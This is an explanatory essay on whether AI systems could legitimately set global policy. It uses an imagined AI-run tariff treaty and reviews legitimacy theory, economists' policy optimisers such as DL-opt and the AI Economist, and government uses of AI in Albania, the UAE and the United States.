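# Can AI Decide Global Policy Legitimately? Machine Decisions, Democratic Deliberation and Disagreement over Values

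## What would it mean for a machine to decide a global question?

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. Countries negotiate tariffs in trade treaties, and each government then answers to its own public for what it conceded and what it gained. AI systems can already calculate which taxes and tariffs would score best on a stated goal, and some people would like such systems to make these decisions instead of politicians. If the members of a treaty agreed to try this, they would stop negotiating, and a single AI system would set every member's tariffs on every product and revise them each year. Cheap imported steel could then help carmakers in one country and close a mill in another, although no minister in either country would have chosen that result.

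This imagined arrangement (the "tariff case") is an example of governance by AI. The political theorists Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, use that phrase for institutions that build AI systems into their own decision-making, as when a public authority automates decisions about welfare benefits. Governance of AI means the laws, standards and company guidelines that steer how people develop and use the technology, such as the European Union's AI Act. The two overlap, since a treaty that put an AI in charge of tariffs would need rules for that AI. But a person could want strict rules for AI and still want an AI to set tariffs.

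### Three jobs, and how much of each to hand over

Setting a tariff involves three jobs. The first is choosing the goal. The treaty's members might want the highest total income, steady prices, protection for the poorest farmers, or enough domestic steel to get through a war. For a machine, somebody has to turn the goal into an objective function, a formula that gives each outcome a score, which the system tries to maximize. The second job is choosing the policy that best serves the goal, in this case a list of tariff rates. The third is carrying out the policy. Customs officers have to inspect each crate, decide whether its contents count as steel pipe or machine parts, and collect the money.

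These jobs overlap. Suppose the members choose total income as the goal and leave the rates to the system. The system still has to decide whether a tariff falls in one year or over ten. A formula that counts only the final level of income gives no weight to what happens in the meantime, including to steelworkers who are laid off with no time to retrain. Whoever wrote the formula has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much a bad decade for those workers counts.

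Erman and Furendal connect the jobs to different sources of power. Citizens authorise some bodies directly, as when they elect a parliament, and these authorised bodies set the overall aims. They hand limited power to mandated bodies, such as government agencies, which work out policies and apply them. Erman and Furendal see no objection in principle to using AI in mandated work, and allow that an AI system might even become a mandated body itself. They deny that it could be an authorised one, because the people who must obey the rules should have had the chance to take part as equals in setting the aims. One could object that voters already authorise members of parliament to decide for them, and could authorise a machine in the same way. Erman and Furendal reply that this assumes somebody has already set the agenda, which people ought to settle together. The reply seems too quick, since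 parliaments set much of their own agenda, but it does show that the dispute is sharpest over the choice of the goal.

For any of the three jobs, the members can give the machine more or less control. It can advise, forecasting what different tariffs would do while ministers set the rates. It can draft a complete list of rates that takes effect only once ministers approve it. It can decide subject to override, so that new rates apply from the first of January unless ministers stop them. Or it can decide with no human review.

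Moving from approval to override changes what happens when ministers do nothing. If they must approve the machine's draft, the old tariffs stay until they do, whereas if they can only override its decision, the machine's tariffs stand until they do. This could matter a great deal in a treaty with many members, because if an override needs everyone's agreement, a single government that likes the new rates can keep them in force against all the others.

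In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows a similar scale from the debate about military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", the software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it sorts through the data constantly and issues recommendations or court summonses by itself, though officials can decline to act on them. With humans "out of the loop", the software makes every decision.

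A human in the loop may make little difference, however, if that person cannot judge the output. Danaher distinguishes systems whose workings people can explain in ordinary language from those that rely on factors too complex for people to understand, and points out that officials may be ill-equipped to second-guess the latter. For example, a minister might receive a draft of eight thousand tariff rates, each of which depends on all the rest. The minister could see that the duty on ceramic tiles had doubled, but could not say why, or what would go wrong elsewhere if it were lowered again. Rejecting the whole draft would be drastic, and sending it back would require a reason, so the minister would sign it.

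This argument is about what people are able to do, and it doesn't measure how often officials approve such drafts without checking them. A minister who cannot follow the calculation can still hire another team to test it, compare last year's forecasts with what happened, or reject a draft because of a result anyone can see, such as an idle port. Approval is meaningful when ministers have the staff, time and power to do these things, and the poorest members of a treaty are the least likely to have them.

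Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related distinction in a November 2026 post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In February, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he had spoken of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The tariff case involves both governance and a specific task, because someone has to govern by choosing a formula before a machine can find the rates that maximise it, a task much like finding a molecule that binds to a protein.

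### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the right of an institution to make decisions that bind people. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates this right from the belief that an institution has it. People who argue over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of global trade, are typically arguing about whether it is entitled to do what it does, and an opinion poll would not settle that. The belief is called perceived legitimacy, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. Either can exist without the other. A treaty body might win public trust for its tariff machine through misleading advertising, and the public might loathe a body that has the right to set tariffs.

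Buchanan and Keohane argue that the right to rule has two parts. Those who run the institution must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people subject to the rules must also have a moral reason to follow them, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on whether they think each rule is good. Someone who joined a club and agreed to its rules has such a reason even when one of the rules is silly. In the tariff case, a government has such a reason if it ought to respect a rate it thinks is mistaken. If it has reason to comply only when the rates suit it, the machine offers useful suggestions but has no authority.

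Such a right might come from three sources. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) added "throughput" legitimacy for the process between them. Input legitimacy comes from people's influence on decisions, as when farmers and steelworkers elect the governments that choose what the tariff system should aim for. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the procedure. The treaty body might publish the formula and the data, hear importers and unions before new rates take effect, and answer for its mistakes. Output legitimacy comes from results. The tariff system would earn it by bringing the cheaper food or steadier work that people in the member countries wanted.

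These sources of legitimacy can only partly replace one another. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that even the best procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. A bad procedure can also undermine both. In 1999, charges of nepotism and abusive contracting forced Jacques Santer's European Commission to resign, and the scandal obscured the Commission's achievements. Much of what engineers can offer to make a tariff machine more acceptable is throughput, such as published code, audit trails and plain-language explanations. If Schmidt is right, none of it can replace votes or good results. However, Schmidt's claim is largely about what citizens will accept, and it assumes that the EU already has authority to govern, which cannot be assumed of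 a new tariff machine.

Legitimacy is also distinct from justice. The philosopher John Rawls thought that legitimacy demands less, so an institution can fall short of justice and still have the right to rule, although a just institution is always legitimate. Philip Pettit separates the two more sharply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, he calls a state just if the order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. On a view like Pettit's, a system with no right to set tariffs could still set perfectly fair ones. Buchanan and Keohane add a practical reason to keep the standards separate. Progress towards justice needs institutions that work, but governments disagree about what justice requires. If each supported only the institutions it considered fully just, they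 could hardly support any in common.

Efficiency is how much a decision-maker achieves with the time and money it uses. In a post, Amodei doubts that autocracy produces better or faster decisions, but argues that even if it did, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for them. Amodei adds that this argument applies "word for word" to governance by AI. Someone who thinks a government's right to rule comes from good results will not accept that legitimacy is separate from those results. Popularity, which is whether people like a decision, is also distinct from legitimacy. A voter may hate a tariff cut and still think the treaty body was entitled to make it, or be delighted with the cut but appalled that a machine made it.

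### Talking, voting and adding up

Democratic deliberation is the public exchange of reasons among people of equal standing before a collective decision. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation itself more loosely, as communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They chose a thin definition so that "bad deliberation" would not be a contradiction. Many theorists now count personal testimony as well as formal argument, so a steelworker's account of what happened to a town after the mill closed belongs in the discussion alongside an economist's forecast.

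Deliberation need not end in agreement, and when it does not, people usually vote. Bächtiger and colleagues treat deliberation and voting as stages of one process, in which talking helps people understand the issue and one another, leads to agreement where possible, and otherwise clarifies what the vote is about.

Adding up preferences is different from voting, though the two can look alike. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) uses the term "aggregation rule" for any function that turns a group's votes or preferences into one collective decision or ranking. Majority rule is the best-known example. Such a function can take either votes or preferences as input, but people cast votes in order to decide, whereas a machine could estimate their preferences from a survey or shopping records without their taking part in any decision.

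It also matters whether preferences are added up before or after people deliberate. In a Deliberative Poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed with colleagues, organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people about a policy, give them balanced briefing materials and a weekend of group discussion, and then ask the same questions again. List reports that the results suggest opinions tend to change and participants become better informed, though they are not normally unanimous at the end. A tariff system that collected preferences before such a weekend could therefore get different numbers from one that collected them afterwards, and we cannot tell from the arithmetic which numbers to use.

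Several words describe rule by those who supposedly know best. Technocracy is rule by technical experts, who choose the means and sometimes the ends. Epistocracy, an idea Danaher takes from the philosopher David Estlund, is rule by those who know most about politics and policy. Algocracy is Danaher's term for governance in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in decisions. Danaher uses it neutrally and does not mean that computers seize power. A treaty under which ministers still sign every tariff could create an algocracy if software determines what information reaches them and which options they can consider.

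### Disagreement about facts and about values

Governments may disagree about facts, such as whether a lower steel tariff will close a mill or how many jobs cheaper steel will create in car plants. Better data and models can narrow these disagreements, even if they never remove them. But suppose every government accepted the same forecast, that cutting the tariff would make many car buyers slightly better off and ruin one town. They could still disagree about whether to cut it, because they disagree about whose loss matters more. That is a disagreement about values, and a more accurate forecast would not resolve it. In real trade disputes, the two kinds of disagreement are usually hard to separate, which makes it easy to present a choice between values as a technical finding.

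Berlin and Rawls gave two well-known explanations of why disagreements about values last. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, defended value pluralism, the view that basic values such as liberty, equality and security can conflict and have no single correct ranking or common measure. On this view, a government that gives up some prosperity to keep a farming region alive has chosen one real good over another and has not necessarily miscalculated. Rawls focused on how people make judgments. Informed people who argue in good faith still weigh the same evidence differently, partly because they have lived different lives, and Rawls thought that free societies should expect this reasonable disagreement to last.

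The two claims are independent and raise different problems for a tariff machine. If Berlin is right, there is no uniquely correct objective function, so even a highly intelligent system could not discover one. Even if Berlin is wrong and a correct one might exist, if Rawls is right, people could reasonably fail to recognise it, and the machine would still be imposing a ranking of values that they had good grounds to doubt.

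Disagreement of this sort is also why legitimacy matters. Buchanan and Keohane compare trade institutions with the rule of the road. People do not much mind which side of the road they drive on, as long as everyone uses the same side, so no question of legitimacy arises. With trade, governments may all agree that some common institution is better than none but still want different ones, because their interests and moral views differ. They need a standard for accepting an institution that does not require them to agree about justice first.

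### What makes a question global

A question is global, in the sense that matters for the tariff case, when its effects cross borders and no single electorate includes everyone affected. A city's parking charges are not global in this sense, but a national tariff comes close, because foreign workers whose factory loses its market have no vote in the country that imposed it.

International institutions tie countries together without giving them a common electorate. Buchanan and Keohane observe that states must belong to the WTO to take an effective part in the world economy, yet membership obliges them to accept many intrusive rules. WTO policies on intellectual property in essential medicines can also harm individuals who never had a direct say in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines democracy broadly enough to cover any group that makes binding decisions with some equality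 among its members, including global organisations. But the members of the treaty in the tariff case are governments, some of them unelected, rather than a group of citizens, and its tariffs also affect people in countries that never signed.

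## What do AI systems already do in making trade and public policy?

Economists have written software that works out what tariffs a machine might choose if a treaty put it in charge of them, though no treaty has done so. Other researchers have trained AI systems to design income taxes and rules for sharing out money. All of these systems work inside simulated economies or online games. Governments have mostly used AI for routine tasks, such as answering citizens' questions and drafting documents, although a few have announced much more ambitious uses. In each of the cases below, people still hold the legal power to decide.

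### How a policy optimiser works

A policy optimiser uses a model of the economy, a set of equations or a simulation that predicts what people and firms would do under a given policy. The optimiser's designers specify the policies it can choose from, such as any tariff from zero upwards on each product, and write an objective function that scores each policy. The software then searches for the policy with the highest score.

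Suppose a country taxes imported steel at 10% and wants the highest possible national income. The software calculates income at 10% and again at 10.1%. If income is higher at 10.1%, it raises the tariff a little and makes the comparison again, and it stops when no small change helps. With hundreds of tariffs, each of which alters the effects of the others, it calculates how income would respond to every one of them and then adjusts them all together:

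new tariffs = old tariffs + step size × slope

The slope is the change in income for a small rise in each tariff. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way, adjusting the network's internal settings instead of tariffs. The method can get stuck on a set of tariffs that no small change would improve, even if a very different set would score higher.

Most of the difficulty is predicting how people will adapt. A higher steel tariff raises carmakers' costs, so they might buy less steel, charge more or sell fewer cars abroad. Workers then change jobs and wages shift, which changes the cost of making steel. Before the software can score a tariff, it has to find wages, prices and trade flows that are consistent with one another once everyone has responded. Foreign governments may also respond with their own tariffs, in which case the best tariff for one country depends on what the others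 do.

### Tariffs for seven regions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built an optimiser of this kind, called DL-opt, in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy*. "DL" stands for "deep learning", which is slightly misleading because no neural network learns about trade from data. DL-opt uses deep-learning software to calculate slopes through very long chains of arithmetic, but its economic model is a conventional set of equations, and its forecasts are only as good as those equations.

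The model divides the world into the United States, China, Japan, the European Union, Brazil, India and the rest of the world. It has 44 sectors, of which 22 trade across borders. Each region can set a different tariff on goods from each of those 22 sectors for each of the other six regions, which makes 924 tariffs in all. The model starts from trade and tariffs as they were in 2017. Each region's objective is its own real income, meaning income adjusted for prices.

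To simulate a trade war, DL-opt finds the best tariffs for one region while the others keep theirs fixed. It repeats this for each region in random order until none can gain by changing, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. In 2014, a similar calculation with fewer industries and no supply chains took another economist four days. DL-opt took about five hours on one laptop processor, even though it also calculated industrial subsidies.

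When the regions could use only tariffs, the average rate was 42%. When they could also subsidise their own industries, it fell to 35%. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by economies of scale. In the model, making computers gets much cheaper as the industry grows, so every government wants a large computer industry at home. A government can enlarge the industry directly with a subsidy, but without subsidies it has to keep foreign computers out, which takes a very high tariff.

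In the example closest to the tariff case, Wang and colleagues replaced the seven competing governments with a single planner that set every region's tariffs to maximise average real income across the world. The average tariff fell to 3.31%, or 2.23% if the planner could also set subsidies. The table gives the percentage change in each region's real income compared with 2017.

| Region | Trade war | Planner sets tariffs | Planner sets tariffs and subsidies |
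|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.01 | 0.19 | 2.82 |
| China | −2.56 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| European Union | −1.80 | 0.19 | 1.78 |
| Japan | −2.21 | 0.37 | 1.39 |
| India | −1.84 | 2.34 | −0.27 |
| Brazil | −2.08 | 0.08 | 3.46 |
| Rest of the world | −2.33 | 0.06 | 1.88 |

Every region loses from the trade war and gains when the planner sets tariffs, but four of the seven gain less than 0.2 percent. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding a trade war, which governments can also do by negotiating.

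India's results are more troubling. It gains more than any other region when the planner controls only tariffs, but it is the only region to lose when the planner also controls subsidies. The loss results from how the planner weights regions, not from a calculation error. Each region is weighted by its share of world income, and India's share of income is far smaller than its share of population, so a loss there lowers the planner's score only slightly. A planner instructed to leave no region worse off would have had to choose different policies. People who disagree about which of these planners a treaty should use are disagreeing about values.

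The model also leaves out many of the people who worry most about tariffs. Each region has one typical consumer, and workers move freely between sectors, so a steelworker who loses a job immediately finds another at the going wage. The model is also static. It compares two equilibria and omits the years between them, when a mill town might struggle for a decade.

Errors in setting policy could also matter. Wang and colleagues tested what would happen if China set its subsidies imprecisely while every other region set its own perfectly. In each of a thousand trials, they drew every Chinese subsidy at random from between a tenth of its best value and nearly twice that value. China tended to gain only a little, and in many trials it lost. The test covered only subsidies, so it doesn't show how harmful a mistaken tariff would be. But the large gains in the table assume that the model's estimates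 are right, and estimates of the real economy would be wrong to some degree.

DL-opt allows for retaliation, but only by governments that maximise their own incomes. Real governments also retaliate out of anger or because an election is coming. The treaty's members would still need a reason to keep to the planner's low tariffs. When the regions compete, they end up with tariffs of 42%, not the planner's 3%, so a government could probably gain by breaking the planner's rates as long as the others kept to them.

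### Taxes for workers who learn

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates people who work out their own responses to a policy, whereas the equations in DL-opt fix those responses in advance. The simulated people are workers, played by AI agents, who gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses to earn coins in a small two-dimensional world. Some are more skilled and earn more for the same effort. An AI planner sets the income tax rate for each bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

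Both the workers and the planner use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A worker's reward rises with money and falls with labour. The planner's reward is a score for the whole society. In the best-known version, the score is productivity multiplied by equality, where equality runs from 0, if one worker has all the money, to 1, if everyone has the same amount. A society that produces 100 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 50. One that produces 80 coins with an equality of 0.7 scores 56, so the planner gets a higher reward for it, although it is a fifth poorer. People could easily disagree about which society is better, but the formula ranks them without any discussion.

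Training the planner and the workers at the same time is hard. If the planner changes taxes before the workers have learned how to respond, it learns from behaviour that will soon change. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) address this in *The AI Economist*, a later paper with the same main title, by gradually introducing a penalty for labour and then taxes, and by exposing the workers to highly random tax rates early on. By the time the planner began to learn in earnest, the workers knew how to behave under almost any tax it might try.

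The 2020 paper compared the planner's taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how much people's earnings fall when taxes rise. The AI planner scored 16% higher on the combined measure. It set a higher top rate and gave more to workers on low incomes. In the 2021 paper, the gain on the same measure was 12% in one world with four workers. The gain was 8% on a different objective, which adds up the workers' wellbeing, giving more weight to those with low incomes.

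There are reasons to take these gains seriously. In a simpler economy, where the assumptions behind Saez's formula hold, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula. It outperformed the formula only in the more complex economy, where workers trade and plan over ten tax years. Some of these workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, but the planner's taxes still did well.

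The AI's advantage shrank when people replaced the simulated workers. Zheng and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play for real money. In these games, the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula did, and scored higher on the measure that favours people with low incomes. It is encouraging that a tax tuned to simulated workers did not fail with real people. But the 16% advantage comes from the simulation and should not be quoted as a gain a government could expect. The 2021 paper warns against applying its conclusions to any real economy. Its simulations had only four or ten workers and left out children, pensions and foreign bank accounts.

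### A rule that wins votes

The designers of both these systems chose the goal themselves. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to avoid this. The researchers, working mainly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a system to find the rule for sharing money that would win the most votes from the people who had to live under it.

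The people played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, every player received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. In the unequal versions, one player received 10 coins each round and the others received fewer. The question was how to divide the fund.

Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poor players each contribute all 2 of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. If it is split equally, each player receives 4.4 coins, and a player who had contributed nothing would still get an equal share. If it is split in proportion to the coins contributed, the rich player receives 8 coins and each poor player 3.2. A third rule splits the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player gave. The rich player gave half and the others gave everything, so the rich player receives about 2.5 coins and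 each poor player about 5.

Koster and colleagues first collected data from human players and trained neural networks to imitate how those players invested and voted. The AI system then tried out rules on these imitation players. The rule it found resembles the third one in paying people according to the share of their means that they contribute, but it is harsher, giving almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

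New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which they would rather play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against shares that follow contributions, and 54.5% against shares that follow players' means. In the most unequal version of the game, it won 47.4% of votes against that last rival, which was not clearly different from a tie. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

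Koster and colleagues also trained a second system on imaginary players who cared only about maximising their winnings. When the starting coins were unequal, this system paid out mainly to the three poor players, who formed a majority. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poor players ended up worse off too. The rule learned from human behaviour won 57.2% of the vote against this one. A system that set tariffs could make the same mistake if it imposed heavy terms on a rich exporter on the assumption that the exporter would stay in the treaty.

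Of the three systems, this one comes nearest to giving the governed a say, but it is still some way from democracy. The researchers chose majority support as the objective, and they acknowledge that a system built to please a majority could sacrifice a minority. The players knew the rival rules only as referee "A" and referee "B", so their votes reflected which payouts they liked, not whether they would want a machine in charge. They could also try both rules in half an hour, whereas a farmer cannot live through ten years under each of two sets of tariffs before choosing. Koster and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not support "AI government". They present the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives would then put into practice.

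### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a government minister. According to the German broadcaster DW, Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, "100% incorruptible". News outlets around the world called Diella the first AI minister.

The president's decree appointing the cabinet, however, did not list Diella among its members, and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Even so, 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry without a constitutional basis.

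The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the judges described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and therefore could not be a minister. They wrote that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever holds the power by law remains responsible for whatever an AI system does on their behalf. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wanted a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight, and a way to suspend them if someone might have tampered with the data.

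The court made these remarks while declining to decide the main dispute. It held that the decrees did not set general rules of the kind it could review, and that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a case about the division of powers. Two dissenting judges would have heard the case because they thought a minister must be a human who is politically and legally accountable for decisions, and they did not accept that calling Diella a minister was merely a matter of image. The judges disagreed about whether the government could use the title, but neither side thought software could hold the office.

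Most of Diella's work so far has been clerical. It began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, and 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) credits it with more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents there. The same report describes procurement, the supposed reason for its ministerial title, as a new task.

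Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes the government's new centralised procurement system, in which AI is to analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella is to manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (17 November 2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama said that people with concerns would be able to check the whole process by hand. If the government keeps that promise, these checks will protect losing bidders much better than having a minister who cannot take bribes.

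The promise of incorruptibility was always odd, since people build the system, decide what a tender requires and choose what data the system receives. In September 2026, 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which takes its title from a network of investigative journalists and relays their findings, reported that the agency behind Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. An investigation does not prove guilt. Replacing an official with software gives the opportunity for corruption to whoever controls the software, and outsiders may find that corruption harder to detect.

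Albania has also announced 83 AI assistants for individual members of parliament. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, they are supposed to record sessions, brief members on debates they missed and suggest responses, and the government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. The assistants would have no vote, but they could still influence much of what members notice and say, which is the kind of influence that Danaher's idea of algocracy describes.

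### Drafting laws and regulations

The United Arab Emirates has broader plans. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the country's cabinet had approved a new unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to use AI in writing and amending laws. The AI system would combine legislation, court rulings and data on public services, track the effects of laws and suggest changes. Officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by 70%. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

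The advisory member does not change who makes federal law under the constitution. The cabinet still prepares bills, and the rulers of the seven emirates still ratify them. Voters have little control over either body, so the worry is that AI would help the government legislate faster with few electoral checks. The worry in Albania was different, because the opposition there could at least argue that a machine was displacing a minister who answers to parliament.

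In the United States, officials have used AI to remove regulations and to draft them. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body President Trump created, had built a tool to search about 200,000 federal regulations for ones the law no longer required. The stated aim was to eliminate half of them. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Gemini, Google's AI model.

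American agencies get their power to make rules from Congress. They normally have to publish a proposal, invite public comments and give reasons for the final version, and a court can strike down a rule if the reasoning is poor. AI drafting doesn't formally change any of this, but it could matter in practice because officials find some of a rule's problems by writing it. An official who receives a finished draft within minutes may be in much the same position as the minister with eight thousand tariff rates, although a single regulation is short enough to read.

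### The tariff formula of April 2025

The best-known case of a government setting tariffs by formula required no AI. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, claiming authority under an emergency powers law. The journalist James Surowiecki soon noticed that the rates matched a simple calculation, which divided the American trade deficit in goods with a country by American imports from that country and halved the result. Countries for which this gave less than 10% got a tariff of 10%.

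In 2024, the United States imported goods worth $438.9 billion from China and exported goods worth $143.5 billion to it, a deficit of $295.4 billion. Dividing the deficit by imports gives 67%. Half of that, rounded up, is 34%, the rate that Trump announced for China.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative, which handles the country's trade negotiations, published a version that looked more sophisticated:

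change in tariff = (exports − imports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε measures how sharply imports fall when their prices rise, and φ is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Four times a quarter is one, so the two terms cancel out and leave the deficit divided by imports. (The sign comes out negative for a country with a deficit, and the office treated the result as a positive tariff.)

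The choice of 0.25 greatly affected the tariffs. Brent Neiman, an economist whose research the office had cited, disputed it on factual grounds, writing in The New York Times that the figure in that research was about 0.95. Using 0.95 would have reduced China's 67% to roughly 18%. Half of that is 9%, so China would have received the minimum tariff of 10%.

The formula calculates the tariff that would balance American trade with each country separately. Most economists see no reason to want this, since a country can sensibly buy coffee from one partner and sell aircraft to another. The formula also assumes that American exports stay the same, so it doesn't account for retaliation. Two days after the announcement, China imposed its own 34% tariff on American goods. DL-opt, despite its simplifications, would have predicted some response.

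The tariff formula divided a trade deficit by imports, and it was so simple that people wondered whether it had come from a chatbot. The Verge reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested something similar when users asked for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would even out trade deficits. That does not prove that anyone in the government used a chatbot. Chatbots learn from what people have written, and the formula is an obvious first attempt for a person too. The users had also specified the goal, and there are few other easy ways to calculate tariffs meant to balance trade with every country.

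## Would better results give a machine the right to decide?

Suppose a machine for setting a treaty's tariffs had none of the faults of the optimisers economists have built so far. It would predict how workers and foreign governments respond to each tariff, and it would achieve whatever goal the treaty's members gave it better than any trade ministry could. Some philosophers think such a record could give the machine a right to set the tariffs. Others think it would only make it an excellent adviser.

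### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People enter a goal and some constraints, and the box returns a policy. In rigorous tests it has done much better than human experts and made no major errors. Nobody can work out how it reaches its answers, even in retrospect.

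Sætra's case for putting the box in charge, with AI standing in for it, has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first task of politics is to find out what these are.
2. The society should adopt whichever policies do best by those values.
3. In some areas, including complicated economic ones, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

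If all three hold, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this, and he grants that the argument fails if no AI ever can. He calls his defence "shallow" partly because it leaves out bias, discrimination and individual liberty.

People would still choose the goals, so the proposal gives them more control than the phrase "rule by machines" suggests. The members of the tariff treaty would debate how much weight to give total income, poor farmers and a secure steel supply, and the machine would then find the rates that served those aims. A minister who overruled it would give the members less of what they had said they wanted. This is a strong argument against letting ministers decide because they know more about trade. But it assumes that people can settle the goals separately from the means, which is doubtful if a formula for income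 already sets how much a layoff counts.

Sætra considers five objections. One, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra replies that most people take little part in it now, and that Aristotle himself ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. Another is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that they would have a part, because debates about basic values are easier to join than debates about policy details. He points to WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its decisions were fairer. However, this objection, as Sætra words it, concerns perceived legitimacy rather than the right to rule.

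Some people also object that computers lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Sætra thinks this objection is too broad, since it would rule out software that helps a car to brake. He adds that power cannot corrupt a machine that has no moral character. Others complain that nobody could understand the machine's decisions. He replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge them by results. The remaining objection is that nobody would be answerable for mistakes. Sætra suggests making the producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise the machine.

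These replies depend on two conditions. People must keep democratic control over society's basic values and direction. They must also have control and backup systems, in case the machine fails or they want to use it less. Sætra gives the example of Covid-19, which caused errors in many machine-learning systems trained on normal behaviour. A tariff system trained on ordinary years might do equally badly when a war closed a shipping lane, so the treaty would need officials who could still set tariffs without the system.

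The box also has an advantage over any real system because no human made it. Sætra thinks no group would have grounds to object to the rule of a truly mystical device. But putting AI in power also gives some power to the companies that build it, and most of them want to make a profit. His defence is therefore much stronger for the box than for any system that governments could buy under a treaty.

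### "What makes you boss?"

Someone could accept everything Sætra says about good policy and still ask who may impose it. The philosopher David Estlund has pressed this question against a much older idea, that those who know best should rule. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), he breaks the idea into three claims:

1. Statements about what a government ought to do are often true or false.
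2. A few people know these truths much better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold political power.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) describes how democrats usually respond to the argument that those who know more should rule. Many say that politics is a matter of preference. Others say that everyone has equal political knowledge. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. If no tariff policy were better than any other, a government whose tariffs caused a famine would have made no mistake. It is also hard to insist that everyone knows the same amount about trade, especially once a machine has outperformed them all.

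So Estlund attacks the third claim, arguing in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing what ought to happen leaves open who should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring a right to rule from such knowledge the expert/boss fallacy, and compares it with a claim to rule based on religion. One of the world's religions might be true, and its believers right about how everyone ought to live, but this would not entitle them to govern everyone else.

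Danaher puts algorithms in the place of Estlund's experts. Drawing on Lippert-Rasmussen, he notes that the favoured group need not be wiser in general, and might know better only on certain questions and for a limited time. The tariff machine could be like this, bad at foreign policy but better than anyone at choosing rates. A narrow expert is easier to test and less frightening than a philosopher-king, but knowing more about tariffs still does not give the machine the right to set them.

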